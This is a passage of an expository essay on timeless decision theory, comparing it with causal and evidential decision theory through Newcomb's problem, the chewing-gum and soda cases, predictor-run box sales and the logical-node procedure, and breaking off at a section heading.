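# Timeless decision theory: which problems it solves, and why it is not reflectively consistent

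## Decision problems, causal graphs and two kinds of consistency

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice. An agent who follows it updates on what she knows, then chooses as if she were determining the output of her decision computation, wherever that computation runs and wherever someone predicts its result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the theory in his 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory*.

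Yudkowsky meant timeless decision theory to replace two older theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that gives the highest expected utility when she conditions on having done it. The two theories recommend the same act in most decisions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), which introduces a successor to the timeless theory, points out that they agree in simple settings, where events correlate with an agent's act only because the act causes them. They can disagree in Newcomblike problems, where the choice correlates with the outcome by some route other than the act's physical effects.

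### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that gives the class its name, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier a predictor forecast her choice, and it put the million in box B if and only if it expected her to take box B alone. The predictor has since left, and nothing she does now will alter what the boxes hold. The payoffs are these:

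| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. His agent has "enormous confidence" in the prediction, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), which substitutes a record of 90% correct predictions to allow calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares use 99%. The lower figure is more than enough, provided that it holds for each choice separately, so that the predictor correctly foresaw the choices of 90% of the agents who take one box and 90% of those who take both. An overall accuracy of 90% would not be enough. If nine people in ten take one box and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody, it is right 90% of the time, but box B is always full and the choice carries no information about its contents.

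### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o given a), summed over all outcomes o

Here U(o) is a number for how much the agent values outcome o. An agent computes this sum for every act open to her and picks the act with the largest total. Both older theories use this formula, and so does the timeless theory. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, writes the three as one maximising calculation and locates their whole disagreement in how to compute the probability of an outcome given an act. (He writes the utility term as the utility of an outcome given the act, which comes to the same thing if the description of an outcome includes the act.)

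Altair traces the disagreement over such a probability to the agent's position. She has not yet chosen and will perform only one of the acts on her list, but she has to assign probabilities to the outcomes of each, including those she will reject. To do this she has to suppose, for example, that she takes both boxes, and there is more than one way to suppose it.

Newcomb's problem shows how much hangs on this. Let utility equal dollars, let p be the probability that box B is full given that the agent takes it alone, and let q be the probability that it is full given that she takes both. Then:

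EU(one box) = 1,000,000 × p

EU(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × q + 1,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff exactly when p exceeds q by more than 0.001. An agent should therefore take one box if it believes that p is even one percentage point higher than q, and both boxes if it believes that the two are equal. The disagreement over Newcomb's problem is thus about whether p and q differ, not about money or attitudes to risk, and settling it requires a more precise way to express "given".

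### Bayesian networks

All parties to this discussion use language that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a variable whose probabilities depend only on its parents, the nodes with arrows running directly into it. The probability of any complete assignment of values is then the product of the probabilities of each node's value given its parents' values.

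Yudkowsky's exposition uses a sidewalk that rain or a sprinkler may wet. A smaller graph in the same spirit has three nodes. The season influences whether a garden sprinkler is running, since its owner sets it mostly for dry months, and the season also influences whether it rains. Arrows run from season to sprinkler and from season to rain, with none between sprinkler and rain. The product is:

P(season, sprinkler, rain) = P(season) × P(sprinkler given season) × P(rain given season)

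Suppose the dry and wet seasons are equally likely. In the dry season, the sprinkler runs on 80% of days and rain falls on 10%. In the wet season, the sprinkler runs on 20% of days and rain falls on 60%. Someone who knows nothing about today puts the chance of rain at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

The season affects both the sprinkler and rain, so each is evidence about the other when the season is unknown, even though no arrow connects them. The missing arrow means only that once the season is known, the sprinkler gives no further evidence about rain.

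### Conditioning and intervening

Now suppose that a passer-by sees the sprinkler running. To condition on this is to revise all the probabilities on learning that the variable has that value. Bayes's rule raises the probability of the dry season from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and the chance of rain follows it down: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Nobody supposes that the sprinkler keeps the rain off. The passer-by has learned something about the season.

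Suppose instead that the passer-by climbs the fence and turns the sprinkler on. Intervening on a variable means cutting the arrows that lead into it and then setting its value, so that only its descendants change. The sprinkler's setting no longer depends on the season, so the factor P(sprinkler given season) drops out of the product. The season's probability stays at 0.5 and the probability of rain stays at 0.35. Pearl writes this intervention as do(sprinkler on). The probability of rain given that the sprinkler is on is 0.20, while the probability of rain given do(sprinkler on) is 0.35. If the graph also had an arrow from the sprinkler to a node for a wet sidewalk, the intervention would change that node, because it cuts only the arrows that lead into the sprinkler.

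The two numbers correspond to different ways of collecting data. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) apply this point to decisions in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. A conditional probability can be estimated by watching similar agents in the same situation and recording what they do and what they get. To estimate an interventional probability, an experimenter has to assign the acts at random. In a Newcomb experiment, the assignment must also come from outside, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

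Newcomb's problem has the same causal structure as the garden example. MacDermott and colleagues draw it as a causal graph in which the agent's predisposition to take one box or two is a common parent of her decision and of the prediction, which together determine the payoff. The predisposition corresponds to the season, the decision to the sprinkler, and the prediction to the rain. Evidential theorists condition on the decision. Because the decision is evidence about the predisposition, and therefore about the prediction, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, and they take one box. Causal theorists intervene on the decision, which leaves the probability of the prediction unchanged whichever act she chooses, so p equals q and they take both boxes.

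The result of an intervention also depends on which arrows the graph contains. MacDermott and colleagues also give a plain Bayesian network for the problem, with an arrow straight from decision to prediction. Conditioning in this network gives the right probabilities. But the arrow is not causal, so intervening on the decision would wrongly change the prediction too. Whether a graph is suitable for intervention therefore depends on facts about the world beyond these correlations. Timeless decision theory makes use of this dependence on the graph. A timeless agent intervenes, as a causal agent does, but her graph has an extra "logical node" for the output of her decision computation, and she intervenes on that node.

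### Dynamic and reflective consistency

Nothing so far shows which way of computing the probability is better. Philosophers have consulted their intuitions about the boxes for decades without agreeing. Yudkowsky instead tests whether an agent's choices and her choice of rule are consistent by her own standards.

An agent is dynamically consistent if she chooses at the time of action what she would have committed to beforehand. The classic example of a failure is Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer for the rocks and so had his crew tie him to the mast. Failures are more interesting for decision theory when the agent's desires do not change, as his did.

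On the day before the predictor examines her, a causal agent knows that she will take both boxes tomorrow, once they are filled. The predictor will foresee this with probability 0.9, so she expects 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. A notary now offers her a binding contract to take only box B, which the predictor will be able to read. Signing today would causally affect tomorrow's prediction, so her causal reasoning takes full account of the effect, and with the contract she expects 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $799,000 for it. A day later the boxes are sealed, and by the same reasoning she would pay up to $1,000 to get out of the contract. Between the two days she has learned nothing about what is in box B, and her desire for money has not changed.

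An agent is reflectively consistent if she never prefers, by her own lights, to have a different decision rule. If the causal agent could rewrite her decision procedure, instead of using a notary, she would do so before the prediction, because a version of herself that takes one box can expect box B to be full. She can still believe that two-boxing is correct for anyone who finds the boxes already filled, yet conclude, using causal decision theory itself, that it is a bad rule to have when the predictor makes its prediction.

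Signing a contract is similar to rewriting one's decision rule, but a contract binds only a single act. An agent who needs a contract for each new predictor must foresee each problem, find a notary and pay the fee. She would not have to do this if her decision rule already selected the act she would have bound herself to.

No decision rule could be reflectively consistent on every possible problem. For any rule R, a benefactor could offer a million dollars to anyone who does not use R, whatever they choose, and users of R would then want to replace it, however sensible it was. Wanting to switch rules therefore counts against the current rule only if the problem is fair, and much of the argument over timeless decision theory is about which problems are fair. The theory is reflectively consistent on Newcomb's problem, but on some other problems its users would want to replace it.

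### Why a third theory

Yudkowsky was discussing the theory in public before the paper came out. The forum LessWrong's index of posts on *Timeless Decision Theory* lists his "Problems I Can't Solve", dated 20 July 2009. In another post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he answered Wei Dai's complaint that he should have mentioned sooner how much the theory had to do with logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about the results of calculations. He also summarised the theory there in one sentence, saying that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of an abstract computation. Altair says the theory was inspired by Douglas Hofstadter's 1980s idea of "superrationality", which holds that players who reason alike can expect to reach the same choice and should choose with that in mind.

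The search for a new theory began because each of the older theories seemed to fail where the other succeeded. Causal agents end up poor in Newcomb's problem, while evidential agents do badly in medical cases, where they give up a harmless pleasure merely because it is a symptom of a disease they cannot influence. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that someone who switched between the two theories could in principle outperform someone who always followed either one, which counts against both as theories of rationality. But she would need a principle for deciding when to use each theory.

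Yudkowsky found a hint in which contracts a causal agent would accept. She would readily sign a contract that bound her to take one box, if it took effect before the prediction. She would refuse one that bound her to give up the harmless pleasure, even if it took effect before the disease did its damage, because abstaining would not improve her health. She therefore treats the two problems differently in advance, though they look alike when she has to choose, because in both an earlier process that her act cannot affect has settled whether she gets the large prize. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two alike, either taking both boxes and enjoying the pleasure or taking one box and abstaining. Yudkowsky wanted a single rule under which an agent would take one box and enjoy the pleasure, without a contract in either case.

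## Causal and evidential decision theory: the case for each and where each errs

### The case for taking both boxes

A person who faces a major decision should ask, of each act open to her, what would happen if she performed it. Gibbard and Harper (1981, first published 1978) build causal decision theory on this question in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. The beliefs that matter to her choice have the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen", which Gibbard and Harper call counterfactuals.

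In Newcomb's problem, if box B is full, it would be full whichever way the agent chose, and likewise if it is empty. A causal agent therefore uses a single probability p that the box is full, and her expected payoffs are $1,000,000p for taking one box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for taking both. Taking both yields $1,000 more for every value of p, so she need not estimate it. An act dominates another when it does better in every state of the world that the agent cannot affect, and a causal agent never chooses a dominated act.

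David Lewis, another founder of the theory, insisted on this use of a single p. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes him as saying that it is "essential" to use the agent's unconditional probabilities for how outcomes depend on what she does, rather than her probabilities given the act. Neal also repeats an old illustration of the argument, in which box B has no back and a friend stands behind it, looking in. The friend may not speak, but the agent knows that the friend would advise her to take both boxes, whether the box held a million dollars or nothing.

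Causal theorists know that people who follow this advice tend to end up poorer. Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, grants that almost everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars and that most of those who take both get $1,000. He still considers one-boxing irrational, because taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one would have brought. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) summarises a related answer from James Joyce, that the causal agent, unlike the one-boxer, makes the best of the situation she is in. On this view, one-boxers get rich because they face better situations, and the problem pays people for being irrational. Whether it is therefore an unfair test is a separate question, also disputed.

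### The case for taking one box

Richard Jeffrey developed evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges each act by how good the news would be that she had performed it, and chooses the best. She needs only probabilities and utilities to work this out. Part of the theory's appeal is that it does not use causation, which philosophers have found hard to define.

If the predictor is right with probability R about one-boxers and about two-boxers alike, the evidential sums are:

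EU(one box) = R × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

With R at 0.9 these come to $900,000 and $101,000, the same figures that led the causal agent to sign the notary's contract. Neal calculates that taking one box has the higher expected value whenever R exceeds 0.5005. The two theories therefore conflict even if the predictor is barely better than chance, and most versions of the story give it an uncanny record for dramatic effect.

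Arif Ahmed, who has written a book defending the evidential theory, and Huw Price argued that one-boxing has "a better average return". Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question a one-boxer might ask a two-boxer who claims to be the rational one. It has some force against Joyce's answer, because the agent can see how people like her have fared, has no reason to think herself an exception, and is about to join either the one-boxers or the two-boxers.

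Causal theorists have argued against this position by asking what the agent would do if she knew more. John Pollock imagined that a gene explains the predictor's success and that the agent can take a test for it. After the test she would know roughly what the predictor did, and she would take both boxes whatever the result. He concluded that she should also take both boxes without the test. Ahmed replied that the test changes the problem, because her choice is evidence of what is in the box only before she takes it. Assuming that this change can matter only if her beliefs about causes also change amounts to assuming that the evidential theory is false.

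The reply is consistent, but it has the odd result that the agent would pay not to learn what is in box B. Suppose she starts out thinking the box is as likely to be full as empty, and the test would show which it is. If she takes the test, she expects 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000, since she will take both boxes afterwards. If she stays ignorant and takes one box, she expects $900,000. She would therefore pay up to $399,000 to avoid the test, while a causal agent would pay nothing to take it or avoid it.

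### Chewing gum and cats

The standard objections to evidential decision theory use medical examples. Nozick's original paper described a gene that causes both a disease and a taste for academic life. Gibbard and Harper's version concerned King Solomon, so cases of this kind are often called "Solomon's problem". Later writers mostly use smoking, imagining that a gene or a lesion causes both the habit and the cancer. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky uses chewing gum instead, because readers find it hard to set aside their knowledge that smoking does cause cancer.

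In his story, researchers find that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. A second study then finds a gene, CGTA, that makes its carriers both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew. The death rates are these:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% | 99% |
| CGTA absent | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows, and a laboratory test suggests why: the saliva it produces kills the bacteria.

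Yudkowsky also gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for abstainers, but neither can be right if the table is. The rate among chewers is a weighted average of 89% and 8%, so it cannot exceed 89%. The rate among abstainers cannot fall below 11%. The example needs only a small repair. Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry the gene. Then:

P(death given chewing) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.809

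P(death given abstaining) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.198

An evidential agent conditions on her act, so she compares a risk of 80.9% if she chews with 19.8% if she does not, and she does not chew. A causal agent intervenes on the act, so her probability g of carrying the gene is the same whether or not she chews. Her risk is 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g) if she chews and 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g) if she does not. Chewing lowers her risk by 0.03 + 0.07g, which is between three and ten percentage points, so she chews.

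Here the causal agent seems clearly right. Suppose half of a population carries the gene. If everybody followed the evidential advice, 55% would die of abscesses, compared with 48.5% if everybody chewed. Abstaining gives each person better news about her genes but lowers her chance of survival. Causal theorists call this "managing the news", a charge that Gallow reports in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*. The evidential advice does no such harm in Newcomb's problem, where people would average $900,000 if everybody followed it and the predictor kept its accuracy.

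Altair works through a variant in which the act does not protect anyone. Toxoplasmosis is an infection with a parasite that lives mainly in cats. Suppose that the infection sometimes causes serious symptoms and also makes people adore cats. (He stresses that he is making no medical claims.) Adoring cats has a small benefit s, and the symptoms have a large cost B. The expected utilities for an evidential agent are:

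EU(adore cats) = s − B × P(symptoms given adoring cats)

EU(don't) = −B × P(symptoms given not adoring cats)

She therefore adores cats only if s/B is greater than the difference between the two probabilities. If the symptoms are a thousand times as bad as the cats are good, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is enough to stop her from adoring them. For a causal agent, the probability of symptoms is the same in both sums, so she is better off by s with the cats. Altair objects to the evidential agent applying any such condition. Her affection for cats has no effect on whether she is infected, so the strength of the correlation should not matter to her.

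### The tickle defence

Evidential theorists reply that the sums above condition on the act alone, but an agent should condition on everything she knows, including what she knows about herself. If the gene leads people to chew by giving them a craving for gum, she can notice the craving (the "tickle") before she decides. The craving is evidence that she has the gene, and once she has noticed it, chewing is no further evidence about her genes.

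The chewing-gum figures show how this works. Suppose that 90% of people with the craving carry the gene, that 10% of people without the craving do, and that the gene affects chewing only through the craving. An agent who notices a craving has a 90% chance of carrying the gene whatever she does next. Her risk of death is 80.9% if she chews and 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 90.2% if she abstains. If she notices no craving, the risks are 16.1% and 19.8%. In both cases she now chews, for the same reason as the causal agent but without using any causal concept.

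Neal suspects that the tickle defence is too clever. Nearly everyone judges that the person in the smoking version should smoke, but he doubts that they reach this judgement by considering what she could learn from her cravings. He suggests that they reason causally and that the defence came later. Ahmed himself accepts that if the agent can sense the tickle, the two theories agree about the case, so it no longer tests one against the other. The defence removes a counterexample but leaves open what an evidential agent should do if the gene acts on her in a way she cannot detect.

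Such a case might arise if the gene works on the agent's decision rule and not on her desires, so that carriers tend to become causal theorists. Ahmed finds this absurd, because a gene that causes smoking must also cause it in people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them the two theories give the same advice. Ellery Eells objected that rational agents all use the correct rule, whatever their genes. Neal answers Ahmed by describing a society in which everyone knows about the correlation and wants to smoke, so that only their decision rules can explain who does. He answers Eells by pointing to the debate over Newcomb's problem, which has shown that careful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades. Neal's story is far-fetched, but not much more so than the usual one, and in it the evidential agent has no tickle to consult and gives up smoking without any benefit.

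Yudkowsky notes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that, according to the defence's own proponents, the same reasoning favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works by detecting an inclination, and the agent feels an inclination to take one box. She can then be 90% sure that box B is full whatever she does, so she compares an expected $900,000 for one box with $901,000 for both, and takes both. Other agents who reason this way feel the opposite inclination and find the box empty. An evidential theorist who uses the defence to get the right answer about the gum may therefore lose the million dollars that made the theory attractive.

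Whether she must accept this consequence depends on how the predictor works. Neal defines Newcomb's problem so that nothing the agent knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going, changes her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. A predictor that foresaw her second thoughts as well as her first inclination would meet this condition. Ahmed makes the same distinction when he discusses a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice. The program did not exist and the stakes were about a dollar, but 65% of them took only one box. Ahmed guesses that they believed the program had picked up their initial inclinations, in which case an evidential agent in their place should have taken both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this.

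### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky designed another case in *Timeless Decision Theory*, Newcomb's Soda, so that the agent cannot notice the desire that influences her choice. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random, without telling her which. The "chocolate soda" produces a wholly subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the "vanilla soda" produces one for vanilla. She then chooses chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000 at the end of the study, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

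The evidential expected payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $900,000 for the chocolate ice cream and $101,000 for the vanilla, so an evidential agent eats the chocolate. A causal agent reasons that she has already drunk one of the sodas, so she eats the vanilla and collects the extra $1,000.

Nobody can make a commitment before receiving her genes, but a subject can commit to a flavour before she drinks the soda. The experimenters assign the sodas at random, so her commitment at that point is no evidence about which one she will get, and the chance of the chocolate soda is 0.5 either way. Committing to vanilla is worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000, so the evidential agent commits to vanilla. Once she has drunk the soda, she calculates that choosing chocolate is worth $799,000 more, and she would pay almost that much to be released. This parallels the causal agent's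 dealings with the notary in Newcomb's problem.

An evidential theorist can reply that the 90% figures apply to the agent only if she regards herself as a typical subject. If she were certain that her reasoning would lead her to the same flavour after either soda, she would learn nothing from her choice about which she had drunk, and she would take the vanilla. Eells argued along these lines about Newcomb's problem. Neal objects that the argument works only if all the participants are perfectly rational, and a real agent cannot be sure of that about other people or herself. The evidential agent is therefore safest in the soda problem when she is surest of her own reasoning, but that is also when the tickle defence threatens to cost her the million in Newcomb's problem.

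### Selling boxes to a causal agent

In Newcomb's problem the causal agent only wins less than others do, but Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a sale in which she hands over money she could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted her choice and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. His predictions are right 75% of the time, and she knows all of this. She has no way to choose at random that he could not predict.

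Whichever box she buys, it holds money only if the seller was wrong, so on average she loses:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidential agent does this sum for each box, compares the result with the zero she gets by walking away, and buys nothing.

A causal agent uses the probabilities she holds before taking her own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller expected her to buy the first box and the second, and let p₀ be her probability that he expected her to buy neither, so that p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1. The first box holds money if he expected her to buy the second or neither, which has probability p₀ + p₂. For the second box, the probability is p₀ + p₁. The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of at least one half of holding money. Its causal expected value is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys it. Once she has paid, she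 updates on her choice, agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, and wishes she had bought the other one.

A second version turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to call off the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday she treats that purchase as an event to forecast. She expects to lose $0.25 on it, so she pays the $0.20. She could have kept all her money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call this a "Dutch book", a set of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee her a loss.

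Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal theorist's possible reply that a true causal agent would be unpredictable. But the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. If he is right 55% of the time, he can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3 and still make about five cents a sale, while the buyer still expects a gain. Tossing a coin does not help the buyer if the seller can see her toss it and empties the boxes when she does. And a computer program cannot be unpredictable to a seller who has read its code.

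Another reply is that an agent's perspective properly changes over time. This would excuse the causal agent's dealings with the notary, since only a contract signed before the prediction affects what is in the box. Evidential agents reverse themselves in a similar way. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent, they would want to commit to one-boxing before looking but would take both boxes after looking. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence when some event separates the two points of view. They find no such event in the Monday offer, because the seller made his prediction on Sunday, before either choice, and the buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday. The defence also does not apply to the original sale, which involves a single choice.

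The most promising reply is to change the theory. Instead of settling on one set of probabilities for the boxes, a causal agent could consider several, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each act by the set on which it does worst. She would then buy neither box, but she would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where dominance holds on every set of probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their sale a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory, and it is hard to see a good answer for the orthodox version. But since the revised agent escapes the loss, the sale does not by itself show that two-boxing is wrong.

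A seller who can predict causal agents slightly better than chance has a reason to seek them out. This weakens a common excuse for causal decision theory, that two-boxing costs nothing in practice because nobody will ever face Newcomb's problem.

### Two kinds of predictor

Ahmed himself once called Newcomb's problem science fiction. Neal, a statistician, disagrees, and argues that the right choice becomes clear once someone specifies how the predictor works. He concludes that causal decision theory is right about both kinds of predictor he considers, though in one case it recommends taking only one box.

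His first predictor uses statistics on how often people take one box, grouped by traits such as education or height. To collect these statistics, it has to run trials in which it deceives people about its record. In one of his examples, 80% of the population belong to a category in which 5% of people take one box, and the rest belong to a category in which 55% do. By randomising some of its predictions, the predictor can be right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. The theories disagree once accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so this is far more than is needed, and it requires only existing technology.

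Keeping the agent suitably ignorant is harder. If she knows her category and what the predictor does with people in it, she already knows the chance that box B is full, and her choice gives her no further evidence. Neal shows that under certain symmetry assumptions she can know her category and still regard her choice as evidence at the stated accuracy, but only if she has no idea which choice people in that category tend to make.

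He thinks she should take both boxes. To bring out the intuition, he describes an "impersonal" problem in which the predictor treats everyone alike. It fills box B for all participants if most people in the population would take one box, and for none of them otherwise. The participants know that 80% of people would choose the same way, but not which way. An agent who thinks she is typical will treat her own choice as evidence of the majority's, so her evidential expected values are $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. But box B has the same contents for everyone, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply.

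This is a good argument against the evidential theory, but it does less to settle the original problem. Many people are drawn to one-boxing because the predictor responds to each agent individually, and Neal has removed that feature. Someone could take both boxes in the impersonal problem, where no prediction is about her in particular, and only one in the original. She would need a reason to treat the two problems differently, and the evidential theory does not supply one.

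Neal's second predictor is almost never wrong. He argues that nothing could predict people so well without simulating their thoughts in detail, and he assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. An agent who is deliberating cannot then tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the person, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the person's box. Giving each possibility a probability of one half, the causal advantage of taking one box is:

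0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,500

So a causal agent takes one box without giving up any causal principle.

The result depends on two assumptions, both of which Neal states. First, the simulated agent must care how much money the real one gets. Otherwise, causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes. Second, the simulation must be conscious. If it computed the person's choice without any experience, she could be sure she was not the simulation, and Neal would treat the predictor like one that uses categories. On his account, then, what she should do depends on whether the simulation has experiences, even though this does not affect the accuracy of the prediction or the money. Timeless decision theory does not require the simulation to be conscious, because a timeless agent reasons about the output of the computation and need not wonder whether she is the simulation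 or the real person.

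## Timeless decision theory: the procedure, worked on three problems

### Two calculators

Someone can know everything about two machines, be unsure what either will display, and still be certain that both will display the same thing. *Timeless Decision Theory* builds on an example with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Each will multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment, too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. Beforehand, an observer visits both and checks them transistor by transistor. She does not do the multiplication, but a trustworthy source tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

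She should give each number a 50% probability on each screen. If the screens were independent, there would be a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that both show 669,186 and a 50% chance that they differ. In fact, there is a 50% chance that both show 669,186, and the chance that they differ is close to zero.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with bets. The observer could reasonably pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, or for one that wins $10 if the calculator on Neptune shows 669,168. But she should not pay even ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 only if both happen, although it would be worth $25 if the screens were independent. She should gladly pay $2 for a ticket that wins $2.10 if at least one happens, because one of them is certain to happen.

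An ordinary causal graph cannot represent these beliefs. It might have a node for the factory that made both calculators, with an arrow to the state of each machine and an arrow from each state to that machine's display. Before the inspection, the factory could explain why the displays correlate. But the observer now knows both states, and in this graph that makes the displays independent, just as knowing the season made the sprinkler uninformative about rain. Altair proves the general result for a similar pair of machines. If s₁ and s₂ are their states and o₁ and o₂ are their outputs, then a graph that links the outputs only through the states implies that

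P(o₁ and o₂ given s₁ and s₂) = P(o₁ given s₁) × P(o₂ given s₂)

For the calculators, the right-hand side is 25%, which is wrong. Adding more physical causes to the graph does not help, because the observer has already checked every physical fact relevant to the result. If each machine rolled a die instead, and she had inspected both completely beforehand, she could learn nothing about one result from the other. With the calculators, she knows all the facts about the machines and only has yet to work out a consequence of them.

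To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a logical node for the unknown product, with an arrow to each display. If the observer sees 669,186 on one screen, she can now infer the value of the logical node, and from that the number on the other screen. The displays keep their own nodes because, as Altair notes, one of the machines might have a fault. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the example of three slightly unreliable calculators that multiply 123 by 456. If two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, we treat the displays as evidence about the true product and suspect the third machine, just as we would reason about an ordinary hidden cause with several visible effects.

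Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to give it a probability. Yudkowsky answers with a choice between two gambles. In the first, the observer is shot if the product is 669,186. In the second, she is shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. Without a calculator she should prefer the first, which suggests that she puts the chance of 669,186 well below 15/16. The product is in fact 669,186, so she would die, but the first gamble was still the better bet. Enough choices of this kind could show that her uncertainty about the multiplication guides her decisions in the same way as any other probability.

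Yudkowsky claims only that uncertainty about a calculation behaves like uncertainty about a cause, so the same graph can represent both. The arrows from the logical node to the screens do not mean that arithmetic exerts a force on them. The node stands for the output of a computation, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from an algorithm. The output of an algorithm such as "multiply by 987" varies with its input, while a computation such as 678 × 987 has the same output wherever anyone carries it out.

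### The procedure

A person who is making up her mind is also carrying out a computation whose output she does not yet know. If a predictor simulates her, two physical processes carry out that computation, much like the two calculators. Timeless decision theory therefore gives her decision a logical node. She then proceeds as follows:

1. She draws a causal graph of her situation, with the probabilities of each node given its parents.
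2. She looks for nodes that are the results of computations, groups those that result from the same computation, and gives each group a logical node as a common parent.
3. She marks the logical node for the computation she is now carrying out as her decision node.
4. She conditions on everything she knows, including the starting state of her own computation, such as her desires and the question in front of her.
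5. For each option, she intervenes on the decision node, setting it to that option.
6. She recomputes the probabilities of the node's descendants, leaves the other probabilities alone, and works out the expected utility.
7. She chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

*Ingredients* compresses this into a formula. With shorter symbols, it is:

Choose the a in A that maximises Σ U(o) × P(D = a □→ o given K), summed over all o in O

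The agent chooses an option a from the set A. Each possible outcome o, from the set O, has utility U(o) to her. D is the logical node for the output of her decision computation, and K is what she knows about the rest of the world. The symbol □→ stands for a counterfactual, so "D = a □→ o" means that if the computation were to output a, outcome o would follow. She finds the probability of this counterfactual by updating the graph on K and then intervening to set D to a.

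D stands for the output of the same calculation that the formula describes. This does not start an endless regress, because the agent never has to run the calculation to find D. She sets D to each option in turn and compares the results, and the calculation has an output only after that comparison. Yudkowsky says a formal version would use a "Gödelian diagonal", a technique from logic for writing a formula that refers to itself.

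In Altair's formulation, the three theories differ only in what an agent does to the graph before using it to calculate expected utility. An evidential agent leaves the graph alone, a causal agent cuts the arrows into her act, and a timeless agent adds the logical nodes and cuts the arrows into the one that represents her decision. Altair therefore describes timeless decision theory as an addendum to causal decision theory. Yudkowsky stresses that adding logical nodes does not by itself commit anyone to the timeless rule, because an outside observer could use the same graph just to make predictions.

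The theory is less complete than the formula suggests. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper describes the procedure only in words. He postponed the formal version because he wanted to add steps related to Jeffrey's idea of "ratifiability", that an agent should choose only an act she would still prefer supposing she had decided on it. The paper ends without these steps. The hardest part is building the graph, and Altair concedes that there is no algorithm for placing the logical nodes or finding their probabilities. Yudkowsky suggests that for now we "ask a human mathematician" for the prior probabilities of unfinished calculations.

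Causal decision theory also needs a graph and has no general method for producing one. In philosophers' examples this hardly matters, because the story specifies what causes what. For timeless decision theory, the story must also specify where else the agent's computation affects the world.

### Newcomb's problem

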